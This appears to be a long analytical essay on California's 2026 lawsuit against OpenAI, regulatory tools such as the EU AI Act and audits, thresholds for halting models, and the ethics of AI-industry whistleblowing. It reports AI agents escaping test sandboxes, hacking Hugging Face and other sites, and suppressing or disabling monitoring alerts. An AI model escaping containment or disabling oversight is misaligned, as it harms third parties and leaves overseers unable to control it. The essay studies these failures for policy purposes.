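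At a conference in September, Bonta said his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

### What the state alleges

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company the foundation oversees, on 16 November. In its 31-page *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office makes its allegations "based on information and belief", which means that the state believes them but has not yet proved them.

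Much of the case rests on a contrast between what OpenAI told the public and what the state believes it did.

| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products | It deliberately left out or removed protections while training and experimenting with models |
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other parties' resources |
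| Its sandboxes, the closed environments for testing models, were strong enough to hold them | It kept testing despite evidence that they were not |
| It monitored its models robustly | By its own account, it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack |

The first contrast is the weakest. A model that refuses every hacking task can't show how well it hacks, so a developer has a good reason to remove some protections during a test. Doing so makes the sandbox and monitoring more important, and the state has a better case on those. OpenAI has accepted that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

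The difference between "ignored" and "missed" could matter a great deal, because the state alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI clearly knew the models were good at hacking, since it was measuring that. It is less clear whether its leaders knew the sandbox had failed, because OpenAI says the people handling the July incident didn't grasp what another team had seen in May. Records of the decision on 27 June to let the test continue would help settle this.

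The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If the state can identify the policy and the person who decided not to follow it, it would have more direct evidence of a departure than anything outsiders have found.

### The count of 80 incidents

California says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 such incidents when the state sued. The article adds that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Bonta blurred this distinction when he called the attack on Hugging Face "only one of 80 known incidents". An agent that briefly reached the internet may count as a loss of control even if it harmed no one.

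The incidents named in the complaint involve RubyGems (a public code repository), the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and Australian government websites. The state also describes an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, in which an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened.

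When the state asks for a court order, this later episode may help it more than the July attack, because an order is meant to prevent future harm. OpenAI can also cite the episode in its defense, since it noticed within minutes. The state has further evidence that monitoring may not be enough. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

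### The dispute over the subpoenas

California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to do so.

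Some of the delay may be innocent. Lawyers have to check documents for personal data, trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, and seven weeks is not long for that. But OpenAI must have counted the incidents somehow to arrive at a figure above 80. It should have been able to quickly list each one with a date and a one-line description, even if the full records took months. If the state asked for such a list and OpenAI refused, the refusal deserves more weight than a slow response to a broad request.

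California could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoenas without accusing OpenAI of anything else. That would have been a smaller step, but it would have produced only documents. A lawsuit lets the state demand records, question witnesses under oath, and ask a court to order changes while the case continues. The state could also have waited while OpenAI trained and tested new models.

The state also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from raising safety concerns, NPR reports. Bonta's office is asking anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times.

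### What the state wants, and OpenAI's reply

California is asking for injunctions, or court orders, that would require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to restore money it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. It is not asking for an end to OpenAI's research. Conditions like monitoring and secure testing burden a company much less than a halt, so they should require less evidence.

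OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' misbehaviour. He told the Associated Press that this included technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognising when AI agents stray from the company's instructions or goals.

OpenAI's complaint that the state has singled it out has some support. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both reported that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But a regulator has to investigate some company first, and the one with the most serious known attack is a reasonable choice. The complaint would be fairer if Bonta learned of similar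 conduct at Anthropic and did nothing.

No court has ruled on the allegations, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's first formal answer is due in mid-December at the earliest.

### Why the suit does not rest on SB 53 alone

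The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The public nuisance law covers conduct that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people.

A business practice is unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the first claim. But the state can win without proving a breach if it shows that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public.

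SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law seems applicable because it focuses on the development of frontier models, as the law firm Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains, and OpenAI was developing its models when they attacked. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called its failure to cover the attack a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

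Even if the attack falls outside the law's definitions, OpenAI may have broken the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. The state would then have to show what OpenAI's loosely worded framework required. The internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke may not help the state's case, because SB 53 makes only the published framework binding. SB 53's good-faith exemption would also protect some misleading statements, whereas the Unfair Competition Law doesn't require the state to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

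The penalties differ too. Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can bring such a case. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the maximum penalty would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants.

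The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties over the marketing of surgical mesh, under the same law and a related one on false advertising. The courts counted each misleading communication as a separate violation.

Using the older laws has a drawback. To decide the public nuisance claim, a court must weigh potential harm against the social value of the conduct, and OpenAI can argue that the actual harm was small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets. The state replies that it is concerned about the risk to everyone whose computers are connected to the internet.

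Other states have taken a similar approach. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on users, also alleging deceptive practices and a public nuisance. Florida wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, whereas California has named only the two organisations but left room to add other defendants.

Because of California's choice of laws, someone considering a report has reason to document more than a broken framework. A blog post or system card that gave a false impression of how a company tests its models may be just as useful to the state. Once a company publishes a framework, the state can also hold it to those statements under consumer law, even if nobody enforces SB 53. This second way to act on a departure also gives companies another reason to write vaguely.

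### Europe's graduated powers

The EU AI Act sets a separate condition for each step a regulator can take against the developer of a general-purpose model:

1. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel has to give its reasons but does not have to prove the danger.
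2. The European Commission can request any information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. It doesn't have to wait for an alert, and the AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which resembles an informal question.
3. The AI Office can evaluate the model if the information it has received is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
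4. The Commission can request safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Where necessary, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It can fine a developer that has broken the rules intentionally or negligently, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The same maximum fine applies to a developer that refuses a request for information, gives a misleading answer or denies access for an evaluation. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for withholding documents, even if the documents would have cleared it. This gives developers a much stronger incentive to answer than California's subpoenas do by themselves.

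These powers would suit the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers. The AI Office could ask for the company's loss-of-control assessment of GPT-6 Astra and learn whether one exists, without having to allege fraud first.

The Hugging Face attack is a weaker case for enforcement under the Act. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and the attack came from a test that included an unreleased model. GPT-5.6 also took part, so OpenAI could not rely on the exemption for everything that happened. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. The AI Office doesn't have to announce its requests for information, so outsiders can't tell from public cases alone how often it has made them.

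### The federal probe and routine audits

An industry-wide inquiry avoids the complaint that a regulator has singled out one company. In September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. In an inquiry like this, a regulator can ask every developer the same questions and compare the answers. If four of five developers stop a test when an agent reaches the internet and the fifth lets it continue, the regulator can ask the fifth to explain why. But the FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so it can act more easily on a misleading promise than on an honest but inadequate one.

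Audits go further because they do not depend on anyone suspecting a problem. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an annual independent audit. An auditor who checks every test a framework requires would find the missing hacking test even if no employee reported it. An audit also implies no accusation, since every large developer must have one.

Auditors who check only a sample are more likely to catch repeated lapses than a single one. Suppose a framework required 40 tests in a year and an auditor picks 10 at random. The auditor has a 25% chance of picking the skipped test if the company skipped only one, and a 92% chance of picking at least one if it skipped eight. The auditor should therefore check every test for the most dangerous abilities and sample the rest.

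Annual visits are also infrequent for an industry that releases new models every few months, so a model could reach millions of users and be replaced before an auditor looked at its records. Auditors whom the developer chooses and pays may be reluctant to displease it, a familiar problem in financial auditing. Routine checks can make some suspicion unnecessary, but an authority still needs to be able to act on warnings that arrive between checks. The White House agreement that several AI companies signed this autumn would not fill this gap because it is nonbinding, as NPR notes.

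### How high the bar for a halt should be

The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in autumn 2026 would let the government halt the training of a dangerous model. Wiblin, a critic of the draft, describes the conditions. The Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington. The government would have to show that the risk was imminent, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would give no special weight to the government's view. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

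Wiblin argues that this would make it extremely hard to stop a company from doing something very dangerous. He is unsure whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would qualify, because the draft refers to risks that are "present or impending". The draft would also override state transparency laws. Another clause lists a state's power to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The leaked text doesn't connect this clause to the part that overrides state law, but Wiblin thinks the drafters meant to take this power from the states too.

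There are reasons to set a high bar for ordering a halt. One, which Wiblin accepts, is that officials could abuse the power. Some in the Trump administration have been very hostile to Anthropic, and he thinks they could use a broad power to extract political concessions while ignoring dangerous research elsewhere. An independent judge and a short time limit would make such abuse harder. A halt can also be expensive and hard to reverse, since competitors keep working and a company may lose staff and customers.

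Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence of the draft. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and attributed the problem to communication. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state law. The changes it has mentioned so far would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate the existence of kill switches, which shut a model down. Wiblin thinks this leaves the main problem in place, because states still could not halt a model themselves.

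The dispute mixes up how large a risk must be to justify a halt with how sure a court must be that the risk is that large. A law should specify each separately. A judge could find it more likely than not that a model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. That finding meets the ordinary civil standard of proof, even though the catastrophe will probably not happen. If a law refers only to an "imminent" risk, one judge may read it to include a 10% chance, while another may require the catastrophe to be likely.

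In the earlier decision rule, p > C / (B + C), p is the chance that the model would cause a catastrophe that the halt would prevent. A threshold of 50% makes sense only if a needless halt is as bad as failing to prevent the catastrophe. A threshold of 10% implies that failing to prevent it is 9 times as bad as a needless halt, and a threshold of 1% implies that it is 99 times as bad. A 50% threshold is very hard to defend when a six-week pause could prevent thousands of deaths. The right threshold may still be well above 1% if officials are likely to exaggerate risks or use the power selectively.

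The government must also prove its case again every 45 days, which makes a long halt harder to maintain. Keeping a model halted for 180 days would take the first order and three renewals. If the government had an 80% chance of winning each time, and the decisions were independent, it would win all four only 41% of the time. The actual chance would be higher, because the same court would probably treat the same evidence similarly. The time limit is still useful because it makes the government check whether the company has fixed the problem.

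Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same federal court. A dangerous model would then not stay in use merely because one official refused to act. But more people could also bring a weak or political case. If each of 50 attorneys general had a 2% chance of bringing one in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 64%. The judge could reject those cases, and defending a few weak claims seems a modest burden compared with the risk of relying on one official.

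A law could also match the length of a halt to the evidence. Federal courts do something similar with temporary restraining orders, which they can issue quickly to prevent irreparable harm. An order issued without notice to the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days. A regulator might obtain a two-week halt by showing a serious unexplained danger, and a longer one only after seeing the company's evidence. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is based on the same idea on a smaller scale.

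The draft's least convincing condition is that the government must prove that nothing less restrictive would work. Better monitoring is preferable to a halt if it removes the danger, but only the developer knows in detail what safeguards it has and how they perform. California's experience with its subpoenas suggests that a regulator may know little when it goes to court. The developer should have to propose a safer alternative and show that it would work.

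### Inquiring early or waiting for proof

The expected harm from waiting for better evidence grows each month. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer lacks an important safeguard. If the safeguard is missing, each month brings a 5% chance of an incident with a harm of 1,000 on an invented scale. Each month of waiting then adds 0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000, or 10, to the expected harm. If an inquiry would find and correct the problem, and its burden is 5 on the same scale, it is worthwhile even if it brings the correction forward by only a little over two weeks.

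If the chance that the safeguard is missing is only 2%, each month of waiting carries an expected loss of 1, so an inquiry is worthwhile only if it brings the correction forward by more than five months. That is roughly the time between the February allegation and the July attack. If only half of inquiries uncover a real problem, those that do have to save twice as much time.

These sums favour early questions, but they leave out the number of complaints. An office with ten investigators can't pursue a hundred allegations at once, and a minor inquiry may delay a more important one. The office should start with allegations where a breach is plausible and the possible harm is serious. It can dismiss many others after one letter.

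Early inquiries can also discourage candour, as counting incidents can. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the gap in its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and a fine at that point would have encouraged other companies to disclose less. A private question would have been much less likely to do so.

The advantage of waiting is that the case becomes easier to prove. By November, California could draw on an attack that OpenAI had admitted, two detailed reports and a series of further incidents. In February it would have had an ambiguous clause and a company that had disclosed its interpretation of it. A lawsuit then would probably have been premature and might have produced a ruling that made later cases harder to win.

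A letter in February would not have had that drawback. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has a legal duty to preserve relevant records, and a formal inquiry makes that duty hard to deny. Messages about who approved the release and why would then have been available if the state needed them.

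## Going public: disclosure, resignation and outside pressure

An employee can't take back a public warning, so they should normally raise the concern with the company and an authority first. Before going public, they should also be able to prove that the company has departed from its safety commitments, even if nobody can yet prove that this will cause harm. Journalists and other outsiders who rely on published documents break no promise of secrecy, so they can speak up sooner, as long as they check their claims with the company.

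### When an employee may or must go public

Reports to the media raise more ethical questions than reports inside an organisation or to a supervisory authority, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022). Many philosophers think a public report needs justification, because employees have usually agreed to keep their employer's secrets and may owe some loyalty to the employer and their colleagues.

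The American philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known conditions in the early 1980s. He had studied the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. His conditions are:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to an immediate superior.
3. The superior did nothing effective, and the employee has tried the other internal routes, up to the board if necessary.
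4. The employee has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer of the danger.
5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and that the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

De George held that an employee may go public if the first three conditions are met, and must do so if all five are. Because of the fifth, employees have no duty to ruin themselves when it would achieve nothing. CIO Wiki, an online reference for managers, links this condition to the general rule that nobody has to make huge personal sacrifices for others.

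In 1996 Michael Davis, another American philosopher, objected that this theory doesn't fit what whistleblowers actually do. The theory rests on a duty to prevent harm when doing so requires only a modest sacrifice, yet whistleblowers often lose their careers. Many expose deception or fraud that injures nobody, and whistleblowers often fail to prevent the harm they report. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had warned about the space shuttle's seals, testified about them only after the Challenger crew had died.

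Davis based the duty on complicity instead. He argued that an employee must speak out if they learned of a serious moral wrong through work they do voluntarily, and that work will contribute to the wrong unless they reveal it. The employee's beliefs about the wrong and their own part in it must be justified and true. The aim is to stop taking part, so the duty doesn't depend on whether the disclosure will succeed. De George's defenders reply that Davis misread both the theory and the cases behind it.

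A later account, Kumar and Santoro's *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, is mainly about government secrets such as those Edward Snowden revealed. It sets three conditions for justified whistleblowing. The disclosure must be informative for its audience, contain nothing the whistleblower knows to be false, and rest on adequate evidence. The whistleblower must have the right kind of intent. And the information must serve the public interest, for example by revealing an injustice that its victims don't know about.

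Motives are hard to observe, so Kumar and Santoro suggest judging intent by whether the whistleblower expects to lose more than they gain. They accept that this test is not enough alone, since a selfish person may expose a real crime and a selfless one may achieve nothing. Oddly, a law that protects or rewards whistleblowers makes the same disclosure harder to justify under this test, because it reduces their expected loss. A large personal sacrifice is better treated as a sign of sincerity than as a requirement for justified disclosure.

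### A missing safeguard with no proof of harm

Suppose a safety researcher knows that their company's framework requires live monitoring of a model's internal use, and that nobody has set it up. The company has told the public that every required safeguard is in place. The researcher has told a manager, the compliance team and the board, and nothing has changed. But the researcher can't show that the model would harm anyone.

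Read literally, De George's first condition would forbid the researcher to go public, because nothing shows that the model *will* do serious harm. It would also forbid almost any warning about harm that has not yet happened. If a serious threat is enough to meet the condition, the researcher may go public, because the internal routes have failed. But they have no duty to do so, because their documents prove that the monitoring is missing, not that anyone is in danger.

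Davis's theory could impose a duty to disclose without any proof of harm, if misleading the public about a safeguard is a serious moral wrong. Much would depend on the researcher's job, because someone who wrote the false statement in the system card has contributed to the deception, while someone who works on an unrelated model probably hasn't. Resigning quietly would not fully solve the problem for the person who wrote the statement, because the statement would remain public. Davis allows an employee to tell a suitable representative of the public instead, so an employee might satisfy the duty by reporting to California's attorney general rather than the press.

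Under Kumar and Santoro's rule on evidence, the researcher may say that the monitoring is missing but not that the model is dangerous. The political theorist Rahul Sagar, whom they discuss, would still object that someone inside an organisation rarely knows the full context. Another team might be running a substitute safeguard, for instance. Kumar and Santoro answer that every choice involves incomplete information, and that nobody could disclose anything if they had to foresee every consequence. The researcher can learn more of the context by asking the company what it is doing instead.

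The researcher could therefore publish the clause, the date the monitoring should have started, the company's statement and its answer to the internal report. That is enough for others to judge the company's departure from its commitment. A prediction of disaster would add little and be easier for the company to dismiss.

Under the decision rule used earlier, even a provable departure may not justify publication. The probability that the safeguard is missing is close to 100%, but the benefit of a public story is unknown, and could be negative if attackers learn from it that nobody is watching the model. In that case, a confidential report is better.

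The philosopher Sissela Bok, whom Kumar and Santoro quote, calls whistleblowing a last alternative but accepts that an employee may skip the normal routes when there is no time to use them or when the organisation would silence anyone who tried. British and European law makes similar exceptions for disclosures to the public.

### Leaving or staying to object

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* grew out of the question of why Nigeria's railways did not improve even though they were losing freight to trucks. He argued that the customers who switched were the ones who would otherwise have complained most forcefully. The state covered the railways' losses, so exit put no pressure on managers and also removed the best critics.

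In Hirschman's account, loyalty is an attachment that makes people stay and object for longer before they leave. It helps most when they could still leave, because managers then have something to lose by ignoring them. The threat to leave has to be credible, and managers must be able to prevent the departure by changing course. One of the few people able to run a difficult safety test can make such a threat, but an employee who is easy to replace or whom managers would be glad to lose can't. Managers may also doubt the threat if leaving would cost the employee a lot of money in shares.

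Someone who resigns can no longer use the threat of leaving, and the company loses a person who would have objected next time. Suppose three members of a ten-person safety team would each have a 50% chance of objecting to a skipped test, and the other seven would each have a 5% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is 91%. If the three leave and their replacements are like the other seven, that chance falls by more than half, to 40%.

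Hirschman also noticed that people can't fully leave an organisation whose actions affect everyone. A researcher who resigns over the risk of a catastrophe remains exposed to it. That is a reason to stay and object, but it can become an excuse for never leaving, because a dissenter may think staying matters more as the organisation behaves worse.

Leaving can also have effects the leaver did not want. AP notes that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 and set up a company that presented itself as more careful. They gained control over how they would develop AI, but they could no longer object from inside OpenAI, which now faced a strong competitor.

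Resignation makes most sense when internal objections have failed and the employee would otherwise have to take part in the conduct they object to. Before leaving, they should put the concern on record and make sure a colleague can pursue it. An employee who is the only person able to see a problem has a stronger reason to stay than one with five colleagues who share the concern.

### The Right to Warn letter's condition for disclosure

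In the June 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn", signatories asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, a narrower matter than criticising an employer. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) reproduces the condition they attached to this request.

The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily. They also agreed that concerns should first go through an anonymous process, once there was an adequate one for reaching the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise. Until then, they wrote, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

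OpenAI replied that its employees already had an anonymous hotline, question-and-answer sessions with the board and other ways to raise concerns. It also said that unauthorised disclosures could help malicious actors, including countries trying to overtake the United States in AI. That risk is a good reason to keep some technical details secret, but not to hide whether a promised test took place.

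Two years later, companies and lawmakers have only partly met the condition. California now gives covered employees an anonymous internal channel and an authority to report to, but no independent expert organisation they can safely turn to. Employees would still be free to go public under the signatories' terms. But the letter doesn't bind anyone, and an employee who relied on it in court would have only the protection the law already gives.

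A process may exist and still fail, as when a board receives a report and does nothing. The signatories asked for protection after other processes have failed, but they set no deadline for deciding when that has happened. An employee can set one by working back from the date of a release.

### What recent leavers alleged

Several researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 with public warnings. Most of the warnings were judgements about the pace of development or the culture at the company, though they are easy to misread as reports that the companies broke their promises.

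| Person | Stated breach of a commitment | Judgement about culture or pace | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | None | Both Anthropic and OpenAI are racing irresponsibly | No immediate comment, though a senior researcher agreed with him |
| David Robinson, OpenAI | None in the published summaries of his essay | OpenAI moves too fast and relies on fixing problems afterwards | It pauses training or holds back models when necessary |
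| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | No specific one | Principles did not reliably guide the company's actions | None reported |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | A possible erosion of principles, without a named clause | Advertising could lead OpenAI to maximise engagement | No reply to a request for comment |

Coxon, who worked on the first stage of training models, resigned on 8 September after about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued that their safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but he did not call it fake. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such powerful systems.

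In an interview the next day, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. His two statements are consistent if he regards the race itself as irresponsible. But neither describes a departure from Anthropic's commitments that a regulator could investigate. His remark about Anthropic's conduct is mild evidence in the company's favour, although he had been there only four months and may not have seen how it made safety decisions.

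Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he gave up money to speak. That makes his sincerity more credible, but it isn't evidence that his forecast is right.

AP reported that neither company commented immediately. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, replied in a personal post that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This is an important admission, but it would be evidence that Anthropic had departed from its safety commitments only if the company had promised to have such a plan by now.

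Robinson was in a better position than Coxon to notice a broken commitment. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He also led the writing of the system card for GPT-6 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. Robinson wrote in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

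He mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, learning what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures are growing as models improve. He cited the Hugging Face attack and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026), a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. He wanted AI companies to adopt the redundancy and slow planning of nuclear plants and airports.

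Part of this critique can be checked. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. OpenAI could answer by saying how many such people it employs. Whether the company is careful enough is a matter of judgement, though Robinson's judgement is an informed one.

OpenAI replied, in a statement quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", working more with outside evaluators, and improving its real-time monitoring. The company had some evidence that it holds models back. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had performed poorly in alignment tests, a few days before the essay appeared. But its reply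 did not address Robinson's complaint about missing expertise.

Some people who know OpenAI well partly agreed with him. Joshua Achiam, who works there, called the core of the critique "substantial and correct" and said that practices good enough for the models of 2025 no longer prevent serious incidents. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He objected mainly to shipping products with known flaws in a way that speeds up releases but not learning. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment as a massive success and argued that if further scaling proved too dangerous, this was how the company would find out.

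Robinson said he should have stayed and fought for a change of culture but found this nearly impossible at the speed OpenAI was moving. His departure closely fits Hirschman's worry. Robinson wrote the safety reports, and although he can now speak freely, he can no longer object to a misleading sentence in the next one.

Sharma and Hitzig resigned within days of each other in February. Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to make an organisation's values truly govern its actions. Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She warned that the company might use what people confide to the chatbot to influence them, and that the erosion of its principles "may already be underway". Scripps News reports that OpenAI had earlier said it was exploring sustainable sources of revenue. Hitzig's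 concern was serious, but it was about manipulation and dependence rather than a test or threshold in a safety framework.

A journalist who interviews someone leaving an AI company can ask which commitment the company broke, when, and who made the decision. If the person has no answer, their opinion may still be well informed, and it belongs in a debate about what the rules should be. A group of resignations is weaker evidence than it seems, because colleagues who stay and think the company is doing well rarely make the news.

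### What happened to earlier whistleblowers

AIWI, the nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, has published 22 cases from seven AI and technology companies. Its staff chose them from more than 70 as the most closely related to AI safety or to the leading AI developers. Six involve named people, and 16 involve anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI invited the whistleblowers to comment on the accounts but did not contact the companies.

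| Named person | Concern | What followed, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Exit agreements and risks from AI | Public scrutiny and influence on whistleblower law |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Harms the company knew about and hid | Influence on online safety laws in the EU and UK |
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | Google ended the project |
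| Timnit Gebru, Google | Suppression of research on AI's risks | An inquiry from Congress and changes to Google's AI ethics work |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Unsafe driving software and working practices | Investigations and a recall of 2 million vehicles |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Violent and sexual images from an AI tool | Microsoft updated some safety features |

The personal consequences for the six varied. Three founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, and Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed. Kokotajlo risked 85% of his family's net worth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

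AIWI reports that all six named cases had some effect on the company, but it counts increased public or regulatory scrutiny as an effect, and almost any widely reported accusation brings some scrutiny. The sample also favours successful cases, because people whose warnings nobody noticed are unlikely to appear in a list of known whistleblowers, and AIWI left out more than two-thirds of the cases it found.

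On one page, AIWI lists Kokotajlo's case as one of two that significantly influenced new legislation, including SB 53, but in its announcement of the same research it writes that the direct link between his case and policy is unknown. The second statement is easier to defend because many people campaigned for SB 53.

By AIWI's classification, four of the six named people first raised their concerns inside the company. Poulson spent about a month seeking an explanation before he resigned, and the project ended after he and others at Google objected. The cases support trying the internal route first, but they don't show how often it works. An employee who persuaded a manager to fix the problem would have had no reason to go public, and so would not be on the list.

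OpenAI accounts for six of the anonymous cases and xAI for five. In one OpenAI case, insiders said that the company had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released. An investigator could compare the reported testing with the framework in force at the time. Other cases involve no departure from safety commitments. In one, the pressure came from outside the company, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

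Some anonymous disclosures have had quick effects. After journalists published Meta's internal rules allowing chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and senators opened an investigation. The document itself was the evidence, so readers didn't need to trust the source. The philosopher Frederick Elliston defended anonymity on similar grounds, arguing that people can check whether an accusation is true without knowing the accuser's motive.

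Anonymity can fail, however. AIWI describes a report that OpenAI's security staff gave a special version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, emails and documents, then used it to match leaked news stories with the employees who had seen the information. It's unclear what happened to most of the anonymous sources afterwards, so we can't conclude from their cases that anonymity protected them.

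### How outsiders should make an accusation

Journalists and watchdogs should first ask the company a specific question and give it a reasonable time to answer. A few days is usually enough to find out whether a test took place. They can allow less time if people are in immediate danger. A follow-up question is often worthwhile. Google, for example, told the Midas Project about further evaluations of Deep Think only after a second question.

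If the answer is missing or conflicts with the documents, the next step is to publish the exact wording of the clause, the version and date of the framework, what the company did, its explanation, and what remains uncertain. Anyone can check the claim that "OpenAI published no risk tier for Astra," but checking that "OpenAI never assessed the risk" requires knowledge of what happened inside the company.

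A critic who gets something wrong should correct it where the accusation appeared, say what has changed and tell anyone who repeated it. Corrections seldom reach as many people as accusations do, so an accusation needs more checking before it appears if its likely audience is large. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Mills, and a mistake in a post like that would be almost impossible to undo.

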